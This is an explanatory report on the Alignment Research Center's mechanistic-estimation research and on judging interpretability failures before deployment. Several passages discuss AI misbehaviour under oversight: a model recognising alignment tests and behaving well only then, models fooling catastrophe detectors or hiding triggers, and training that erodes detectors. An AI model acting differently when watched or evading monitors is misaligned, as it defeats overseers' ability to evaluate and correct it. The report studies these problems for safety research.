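Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, most of them cancel and the sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for a sum of 1 unless it excludes the case where all the errors have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

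The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour. Ruling these out means proving that no hidden pattern connects them, and the absence of a pattern is notoriously hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than another, but as of 2024 nobody had proved this.

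The center would accept the same kind of reasoning about neural networks. A heuristic explanation is a best estimate based on the structure people have pointed out, assuming there is no other. It often treats two quantities as independent unless there is a known connection between them. Circuit researchers already reason like this. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector, they assume no other neuron cancels the signal until someone finds one that does.

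Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the conclusion of a heuristic explanation can change when someone finds more structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of its researchers, acknowledges that an estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong. It claims only that whenever such an estimate fails, some further argument would correct it. This claim is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that nobody has found the further argument yet.

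Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried the approach on a transformer of the same design that picks the largest of ten numbers. The method follows distributions through the model instead of single inputs. It summarises each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of its values, and often treats quantities as independent when combining them. The average probability the model assigns to the right answer was estimated at 99.992% and measured at 99.990%.

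That match is less impressive than it looks, since a guess of 100% would have been off by only a hundredth of a percentage point. In a harder test, Wu added random noise to the model's weights. Across 100 noisy copies, the estimates were about 2.5 points too high on average. Some of this error may come from the coarse summaries, since using more than ten averages consistently lowered the estimates. The error is still small compared with the gap left by the shortest proofs, although those proofs were about models with four inputs.

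### Counting surprise in bits

An accurate estimate may still depend on coincidences that nobody has explained. The center's surprise accounting includes these in the score. It measures surprise in bits: an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour given the explanation.

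The first term covers the facts about the model that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. These terms are similar to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but they can be added because both terms are in bits.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and some of the connections contain a NOT, which reverses the signal. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

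With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs could just as well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The first observation is that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so the surprise of 256 TRUE outputs falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits.

The next pattern concerns the NOTs. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Next to the inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, but farther along, either both do or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78.

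Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. Since one of them must be TRUE, the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
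| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The center had chosen the top half at random, made a negated copy of it for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR, so there was no further structure to find.

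The pattern of NOTs is true and essential to the final explanation, but on its own it reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Surprise accounting can therefore score a correct partial explanation as almost no improvement. This could be a problem for the center's hope of finding explanations automatically by gradually adjusting them to reduce the total. A search that reached the second row of the table might stop there rather than add the 15 bits that the third requires.

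The formula resembles minimum description length, a principle that favours the statistical model with the smallest total length of the model's description plus the data's description given the model. The center compares surprise accounting to a closely related rule, the Bayesian information criterion. Starting from only the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting has to keep the original circuit and explain why its particular gates always produce TRUE.

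Both methods have the weakness that the number of bits depends on what one considers likely beforehand. The final OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. If 90% of the gates in such circuits were ORs, it would count as 0.15 bits. For neural networks, researchers have not agreed on a set of alternatives to compare a model with, and much of the accounting is still informal.

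### When is an explanation complete?

The center also defines full understanding in bits. An explanation provides full understanding if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random candidates takes 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

The reasoning is that training can produce an unlikely coincidence only by selecting for it. If an explanation requires 100 bits of coincidence and training supplied 40, the other 60 must come from luck or from structure the explanation leaves out, and 60 bits is far too much to attribute to luck. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

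The Alignment Research Center applied this test to models from AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. It released the collection in January 2026, during a debate about how ambitious interpretability should be. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

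The simplest model in the center's case study has ten parameters and two neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here means the smaller one. The center's analysis led to an ideal version that has weights of 1 and −1 and is always right. After reading both numbers, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The first neuron is active, which means the first number is smaller.

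The trained model is slightly inaccurate. Its preference for the second position is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. The model is right if this preference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

In four of the regions, a₀ and a₁ differ in a direction that can't cause a mistake. For example, if x₁ > x₀ > 0 and a₁ > a₀, then a₁x₁ > a₀x₀. The other two regions contain the line where x₀ and x₁ are equal. There a₀ and a₁ need to be almost the same, and they match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The model therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge beside that line. The test inputs come from a normal distribution, under which every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedge's share of a full circle. This is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is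 very close to the measured rate.

The explanation relies on the following coincidences:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four harmless regions.
- About 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

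The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left in the behaviour because the calculation is essentially exact. The four comparisons seem to follow from the four size checks, which would reduce the total to 36. For example, when x₁ is far above x₀ and both are positive, only one neuron is active, and a₀ is smaller than a₁ exactly when one of the weights already checked is smaller than 1 in size.

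Four bits make little difference here, because nobody has measured the other side of the comparison. The center considers 40 bits a plausible match because training probably had to tune the two near-equalities. This seems reasonable, but the only firm limit is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which would be 320 for ten weights at 32 bits each. The test can therefore clearly reject an explanation that needs more bits than the weights do, but accepting one is much less certain.

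For deeper networks, checking one region at a time would fail the test, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the bits required would soon exceed the size of the weights. An accurate estimate can also fail the test. Wu did not count the surprise in the heuristic explanation of the ten-number transformer but strongly suspected that it exceeded the limit.

### A correct account that yields no number

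The next AlgZoo model that the Alignment Research Center analysed has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even at this size, checking every region would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to combine cases. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, which required different amounts of computation and were roughly as efficient as random sampling. The center believes it more or less understands this model, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

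The largest model in the case study has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. For this model, the researchers worked more like other interpretability researchers and looked for features. They found that one neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest input, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Another holds how much the latest input raises this maximum.

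Three more neurons compare the latest input with a maximum, and two of them leave out one of the earlier inputs. After 6, 9 and 2, for example, neuron 7 holds about 7, the difference between 9 and 2. Neuron 6 leaves out the 9 and holds about 4, the difference between 6 and 2. Leaving out an input changes the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number, so these features are useful for the task. The researchers built a network by hand that uses such features for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

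But the researchers could not derive the 95.3% accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections and don't fit the pattern. The hand-built network has 22 neurons, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. They also left out the approximation errors, which grow for the more complex neurons. Their account of the five neurons can be right and still fail a specification that requires explaining why the model is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%. It would pass a more modest specification, such as identifying which neurons track the running maximum.

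The Alignment Research Center challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy mechanistically, with an error no larger than random sampling would give for the same amount of computation. In the comments on the center's announcement, one reader described four neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activations, but the reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by the center's standards.

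Keane also described how the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, so that its position on the spiral indicates where in the sequence a number appeared. Keane found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, and that setting all inputs except the two largest to zero raised it to 100%. The network is easier to study with only two nonzero inputs, but an account of how it handles two numbers can't by itself explain the errors, which occur only when the other eight are present. Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy. Keane replied with a more detailed analysis of the network's dynamics but gave no estimate.

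As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly met the challenge. The center's later results concern other problems. For example, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates for random logical formulas, random tensors and other structures.

The Alignment Research Center can estimate the average output of wide random networks far larger than any AlgZoo model, so the number of parameters is not the main difficulty. But these random networks have not learned anything. The center compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

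*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the center's executive director, presents the research programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is feasible, which the director considers less than 50-50. Nobody can yet derive from the workings of GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems. The AlgZoo result is consistent with the director's doubts about feasibility, since this kind of analysis has so far failed even on a network with 432 parameters.

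### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center treats its work on AlgZoo as a warm-up for automatic methods, and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". This approach departs from an older goal of the field, which *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes as producing explanations that humans can understand. An automatic method might start with a general-purpose explanation that has many adjustable parameters and tune them to reduce total surprise while the model is training, so the finished explanation could be an enormous list of numbers.

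Such an explanation could still be useful. If it gave a reliable estimate of how often a model will do something catastrophic, developers could train the model to lower that estimate without anyone having to read the explanation.

Researchers who relied on an unreadable derivation of a model's accuracy would lose insight that carries over to other models. All three AlgZoo analyses allowed the researchers to build a more accurate network by hand, including one for three numbers that is right 99.99% of the time. An unreadable derivation of the 95.3% or 98.5% accuracy would not have shown them how. Similarly, an estimate of a lender's overall rejection rate would not give a rejected applicant the reasons that the law requires.

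Mistakes would also be harder to find in an explanation that nobody can read. This matters less for proofs, because a computer can check each step and the guarantee holds even if nobody can follow the argument. A heuristic explanation may contain a false assumption of independence, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it. Someone who reads the explanation based on the pattern of NOTs can look at the circuit again and notice that it also has a pattern of ANDs and ORs. If nobody can read the explanation, another algorithm has to find what is missing.

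## Measuring progress against random sampling

Surprise accounting is still too informal to score an explanation of a large network. Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has used a more practical test, which compares the squared error of two methods for estimating a model's average output with the same amount of computation. One method derives the estimate from the model's structure, and the other averages the model's outputs on random inputs.

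Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any model and requires no understanding of how the model works. If a model's output has variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. For example, a model that outputs 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.25. After 10,000 runs, the expected squared error is 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point.

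### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that, given a good enough explanation, a mechanistic estimate never has to be worse than sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The simplest version uses these symbols:

- M is the architecture, such as a transformer of a certain size, and θ stands for its parameters. Together they define a function M_θ that turns an input x, a string of random bits, into a number.
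- π is the explanation of the network's structure, written in a formal language. Its length is at most proportional to the number of parameters.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε means a more accurate estimate and more time to produce it.
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π and ε and returns an estimate of the average output, E_x[M_θ(x)].

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of parameters has an explanation π, that together meet three conditions for every ε. First, G takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the model, up to a constant factor. Second, its squared error is at most ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)], the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. Third, G is mechanistic, meaning it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

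This version has a loophole, because π can simply contain the average output for G to copy. To close it, the center gives the model a second input, c, called the context. G receives a random context and has to estimate the average output over x for that context. The second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The explanation has to be the same for every context. If c is 100 bits long, there are more than 10³⁰ contexts, so an explanation roughly as large as the network can't list an answer for each. The condition applies only to the average over contexts because a context could encode any computer program, and no explanation written beforehand could handle the worst contexts.

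The argument for the principle is that if an estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, some structure must be causing the error, and an explanation can describe it. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. Given an explanation that mentions the shared input, G can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

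An explanation would be useless if nobody could find it. The center therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm monitors the network's training and builds π along the way, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If building π took as long as training, a model with an explanation would cost developers about twice as much as one without.

### The undefined word

Sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so only the third keeps the principle from being a truism. But the center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and instead uses an informal rule that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

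Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show only those 100 outputs and give no structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. If the network outputs 1 for every input, the center expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the estimator is not allowed to answer 1 without that explanation.

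The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general. It can still use randomness to decide what to examine.

For most purposes, this would be a foolish way to treat evidence. The center accepts this drawback because a model that behaves well whenever it might be being tested would pass any number of sampled tests.

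Hilton and colleagues tried to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal property. Random sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single run. Adding up this error for N = 1, 2, 3, … gives V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, in the hope that these would be mechanistic.

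About six months into work on the topic, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a close variant of the conjecture, which makes the conjecture very likely false. Hilton and colleagues checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and are confident that it does not refute the matching sampling principle. Another weakness of the substitute is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have a finite total too, even though they still generalise from the inputs they try.

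The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues now regard it as a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon become good at such formal problems. Since the work failed, the principle still depends on researchers' judgement of what counts as mechanistic.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Knowing a model's structure could help most with rare outputs. Suppose a separate program checks a model's outputs and flags one as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model has shown that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the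 results, using about 3 million runs in total.

A million runs produce one case of each condition on average, so this estimate would be very rough. With 100 million runs per condition, each probability would typically be right to within 10%, and the total would still be far below 10¹⁸ runs. The smaller number of runs is enough only if the conditions are independent. If the three conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

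The matching sampling principle does not guarantee such a saving. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has as much time as a million runs take (ε = 0.001), the principle allows an error of about 10⁻¹², so an estimator that always answered zero would satisfy it.

The center aims only to match sampling in general because part of what determines a network's average output is effectively random. Suppose the average depends on 1,024 unrelated yes-or-no results, and there is time to check 512. A mechanistic estimator can check those and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, which is better but not dramatically so. The center hopes that an estimator that is never worse than sampling will be far better on trained networks, because training gives them much more structure. The approach's value for preventing catastrophes depends on whether that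 hope is correct.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

In 2024, researchers at the center compared two kinds of method for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from language models with one, two or four layers. They chose next words whose probabilities were too low to estimate by random sampling with the computation allowed.

The white-box methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated it to the rare output. Importance sampling searched for inputs that trigger the output, sampled more heavily from similar inputs, and corrected for the oversampling. It treated the model as a black box except for using gradients to guide the search. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better.

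This was a setback for white-box estimation, although the white-box methods in the test used little knowledge of how the models worked. Importance sampling, however, can't help if the search never finds an input that triggers the output. This limit matters for safety because a model might misbehave only when its input contains the solution to a problem that nobody can solve yet.

### Wide random networks

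The Alignment Research Center's clearest success came in 2026, with untrained networks. It studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The inputs are also normally distributed, and the task is to estimate the average output.

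The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of activations at each layer without running the network on any particular input. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how three or more activations vary together beyond what the covariances capture. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, uses them to approximate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the mean of the output. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

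To reach a squared error of about ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so the algorithm's speed advantage grows with the width. This result holds for a fixed depth, on average over random weights, and for high precision (ε² of about 1/n² or smaller). It guarantees that the algorithm is faster once the network is wide enough, but does not specify the width required.

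The center also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Cumulant propagation beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. It often took longer to run, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise the code. Its advantage was larger for rare outputs. With the computation needed to run a network N times, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, where sampling would usually find no cases.

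### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Cumulant propagation gets worse as networks get deeper. Hoping to find better methods, the center started a public contest in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random MLPs and must estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. The score is the mean squared error, reduced for entries that use less than the full budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

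| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | Variants of cumulant propagation, combined with trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | No final results published |

The Phase 1 result went against the organisers' expectation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, they then made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. That is reasonable for a contest meant to improve those methods, but it would make a mechanistic winner in Phase 2 weaker evidence for the center's view than one in Phase 1 would have been.

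Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant wrote that the winners were due on 15 November. As of early December, the organisers do not appear to have published them.

*Everything we tried*, a report by the entrant 504aldo written during the phase, describes a form of cumulant propagation that was then ranked about tenth. It had a mean squared error of about 2 in 100 million with a quarter of the budget. The full budget allows roughly 65,000 runs of the network, and a rough calculation for wide networks of this kind suggests that plain sampling with a quarter of it would have an error about 200 times larger. Mechanistic estimation can therefore beat plain sampling by a wide margin even with 16 layers. It is still unclear whether it also beats the cleverer variations of sampling that did well in Phase 1.

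### Trained networks

Nobody has a general method of this kind for trained networks. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are close to normally distributed, so most higher cumulants can safely be ignored. Training can make a few higher cumulants very important, and the algorithm has no way to identify them. The center wants the explanation to identify these cumulants and to be updated after each training step.

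By November 2025 the researchers had made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first layer of weights is random, and only the second is trained. The explanation stores a set of tensors (tables of numbers with several dimensions) that describe the function the network computes. The average output is an infinite sum calculated from these tensors. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. The researchers were still looking for an efficient method for hidden layers that are large but not enormous.

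That leaves out nearly every network people use. The Alignment Research Center has no method that reliably matches sampling for networks with several trained layers, trained transformers or language models. It also lacks one for some random networks, including recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and MLPs whose depth grows in proportion to their width. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director says that it can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the tiny AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A June 2026 personal overview by one of the center's researchers concedes that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

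### Using the estimates in training

In the center's plan, an estimator uses the explanation built during training to calculate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic on a given distribution of inputs, and further training lowers that probability.

Ordinary training can only penalise behaviour that occurs in the samples, so it does not discourage a catastrophic action that is too rare to appear in them. A mechanistic estimate could still assign that action a probability, which training could then reduce before the action had ever happened.

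The center watches the training instead of analysing the finished model because the model's weights might be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Analysing weights scrambled in this way would be hopeless.

So far the center has shown only that training on an estimate is possible. It trained one random network to imitate another of a different width by reducing an estimate, computed without sampling, of the difference between their outputs. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

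The plan also needs a program that recognises catastrophes, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool it. To address this, the center proposes flagging outputs that look good for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. The overview's writer could not explain how this would work and doubted that anyone else at the center could.

### A former insider's objections

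A theoretical researcher left the center in January 2025 and explained why in a series of posts that year. The researcher put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, while colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%. In 2026, the executive director replied to the main objections.

One critic objected that some facts about a model have no deeper explanation inside it. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data, and anyone explaining the model can only take this as given. But if they can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation is useless for detecting a model that is only pretending. The critic saw no principled way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

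The director replied that the center no longer accepts any unexplained facts about the computation. For instance, it used to think that an explanation might have to assume that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now expects to derive from the rules and the network how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning. An explanation can take only facts about the outside world as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" needs very few parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

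This is a clear answer for networks whose inputs and task are defined exactly in mathematical terms, such as finding the second-largest of ten numbers. For those networks, the center can no longer excuse a failure by calling something a brute fact. For models trained on real text, the reply gives a preference for simple facts but no tested procedure for finding them. The director would postpone this problem until the center can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another researcher at the center had already conceded to the critic that no realistic application can avoid the problem.

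The critic also asked how the limited room in an explanation would be divided among the things it might explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations might use all its effort to rediscover Newton's theory and have none left for finding deception.

The director proposes replacing the single estimator with a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate and m is the computing budget. The explanation π is about as large as the model and has to capture all the structure the model has learned. It does not need to include unstructured details, because a larger m lets the estimator work out more of them. Nobody then has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation, although a very specific question may need its own extra information.

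This removes the problem in theory if an explanation of that size is always enough, but no one has yet confirmed that on a trained network. The director acknowledges that a similar problem remains in deciding which facts about the outside world to include, and proposes including roughly those the model has learned. The critic's gravity example is about such facts, so the reply defers answering it.

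The remaining objection is that explaining everything is too ambitious. The center believes that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably simple explanation. The critic's most difficult counterexample was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but the center's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

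The director's replies do not address this case. The director accepts that the plan has become more ambitious since 2025 but sees this as an advantage, because the center will find out sooner whether it works. *Returning to ARC* argues more generally that mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood almost every surprising result of a computation. That is weak evidence about whether an algorithm can find an explanation of a trillion-parameter model using about as much compute as training the model took.

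The critic also raised a problem with models that rely on other agents. Suppose a model hires people or builds another AI to guard a vault. The statement "they are competent and want the cameras to show a diamond" predicts what the cameras will show, but it is true of both honest guards and thieves who tamper with the cameras. The director agreed that the plan offers no guarantee about AI systems that a model builds.

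The critic thanked the director for the update but no longer followed the work closely enough to respond. In *Returning to ARC*, the director gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. The director estimates that the center's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that the center will know within 6 to 12 months.

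## Judging what a failure case means for deployment

A developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for an explanation of everything the model has learned. Current explanation methods all give wrong answers on some inputs, so the developer must work out which wrong answers matter. It helps to separate three kinds of failure.

A score failure is a bad explanation that gets a good score. For example, the NLA trained on deliberately false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one. A method failure is a false explanation of a particular input, such as an NLA's claim that a passage mentions a king who isn't in it. A decision failure is a bad outcome for someone who relied on an explanation. This would happen if the email developers edited their circuit, shipped the assistant, and found that it still addressed the wrong people.

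A score failure, a method failure and a decision failure can each happen without the others. An auditor who only wants to know what a passage is about can still find out from an explanation that names the wrong king. The email developers' circuit could be exactly right for the sentences they tested, and their edit could still fail on emails that mention three people. The failures also need different remedies, because a score failure casts doubt on every result obtained with that score, while a method failure casts doubt on one explanation and others like it. After a decision failure, requiring a second check before anyone acts may be enough.

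Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a score failure that researchers caught in time. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure may also be wrong, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and could have changed other things. If Anthropic had believed the 0% figure, the score failure could have led to a decision failure.

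### Guarantees, averages and failure rates

Whether a failure makes a method unsafe depends first on what the method is used for. Suppose it gives a false explanation for 1 input in 100. A team that uses it to choose which of 10,000 transcripts to read first will waste a little time. A team that uses it to certify that a model has no hidden trigger has a serious problem, because the one false explanation could be the one that conceals the trigger. A lender has a similar problem, because each rejected applicant is entitled to the real reasons, even if the method is accurate for most applicants.

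If an average is enough, the developer needs to know how common the failure is on the inputs the model will receive in use. Random tests can set an upper limit. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 tests, this chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 tests in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. After such a run, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero.

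The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they aren't copies of one another, and that someone would notice a failure. If the 300 tests were 30 prompts each worded ten ways, and the wording made no difference, they would count as only 30 tests and the limit would be nearly 10%.

Failures found by deliberate search give no rate at all. A searcher picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble and alters them until something goes wrong. Five failures in 10,000 attempts do not mean a failure rate of 0.05%, because the attempts were not a sample of what users send. The real rate could be much lower if the searcher started from unusual inputs, or much higher if the searcher overlooked a common kind of input. (Importance sampling is an exception, because it corrects for its own choice of inputs.)

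A search can still show what the failing inputs have in common, and the developer can then measure how often such inputs occur. For example, a method might give false explanations for scripts whose parameter names suggest limits. If 0.2% of requests contain such a script and the method fails on half of a random sample of them, this problem causes failures in 0.1% of requests, and other problems may add to that. If users might cause the failure on purpose, the failure rate on ordinary requests is not much use, since one person can send the same input thousands of times.

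### Where failures cluster, and what makes them more common

An overall failure rate can be low even when the rate is much higher in the cases that matter most. Suppose 1% of a medical assistant's conversations concern emergencies, so a random sample of 300 contains about three. If the method makes no mistakes on any of the 300, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1% for all conversations but 63% for emergencies. The developer should therefore sample emergencies separately. With no failures in 300 emergency conversations, the limit for emergencies would also be 1%.

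Training a model against a detector can also raise the detector's failure rate. Say a model gives 100 harmful answers and the detector flags 90 of them. If further training removes exactly those 90, the model does less harm, but the detector, whose documented detection rate is 90%, will flag none of the ten that remain. A developer who trains against a detector therefore needs another check that was not used in the training.

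The same thing can happen in a milder form when researchers choose between methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception that lacks them. Researchers who kept the highest-scoring detector could easily end up with this one.

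### Why most alarms can be false

The remaining question is whether another check would catch the mistake. It matters most when the thing a detector looks for is rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is bad, and a detector flags 90% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. For 100,000 answers, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
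| All answers | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are right, or about 4%. This detector would be useless if every alarm stopped a release, but it is quite good for deciding which answers to read. A flagged answer is 43 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and reviewers can find 90% of the bad answers by reading about 2% of all answers.

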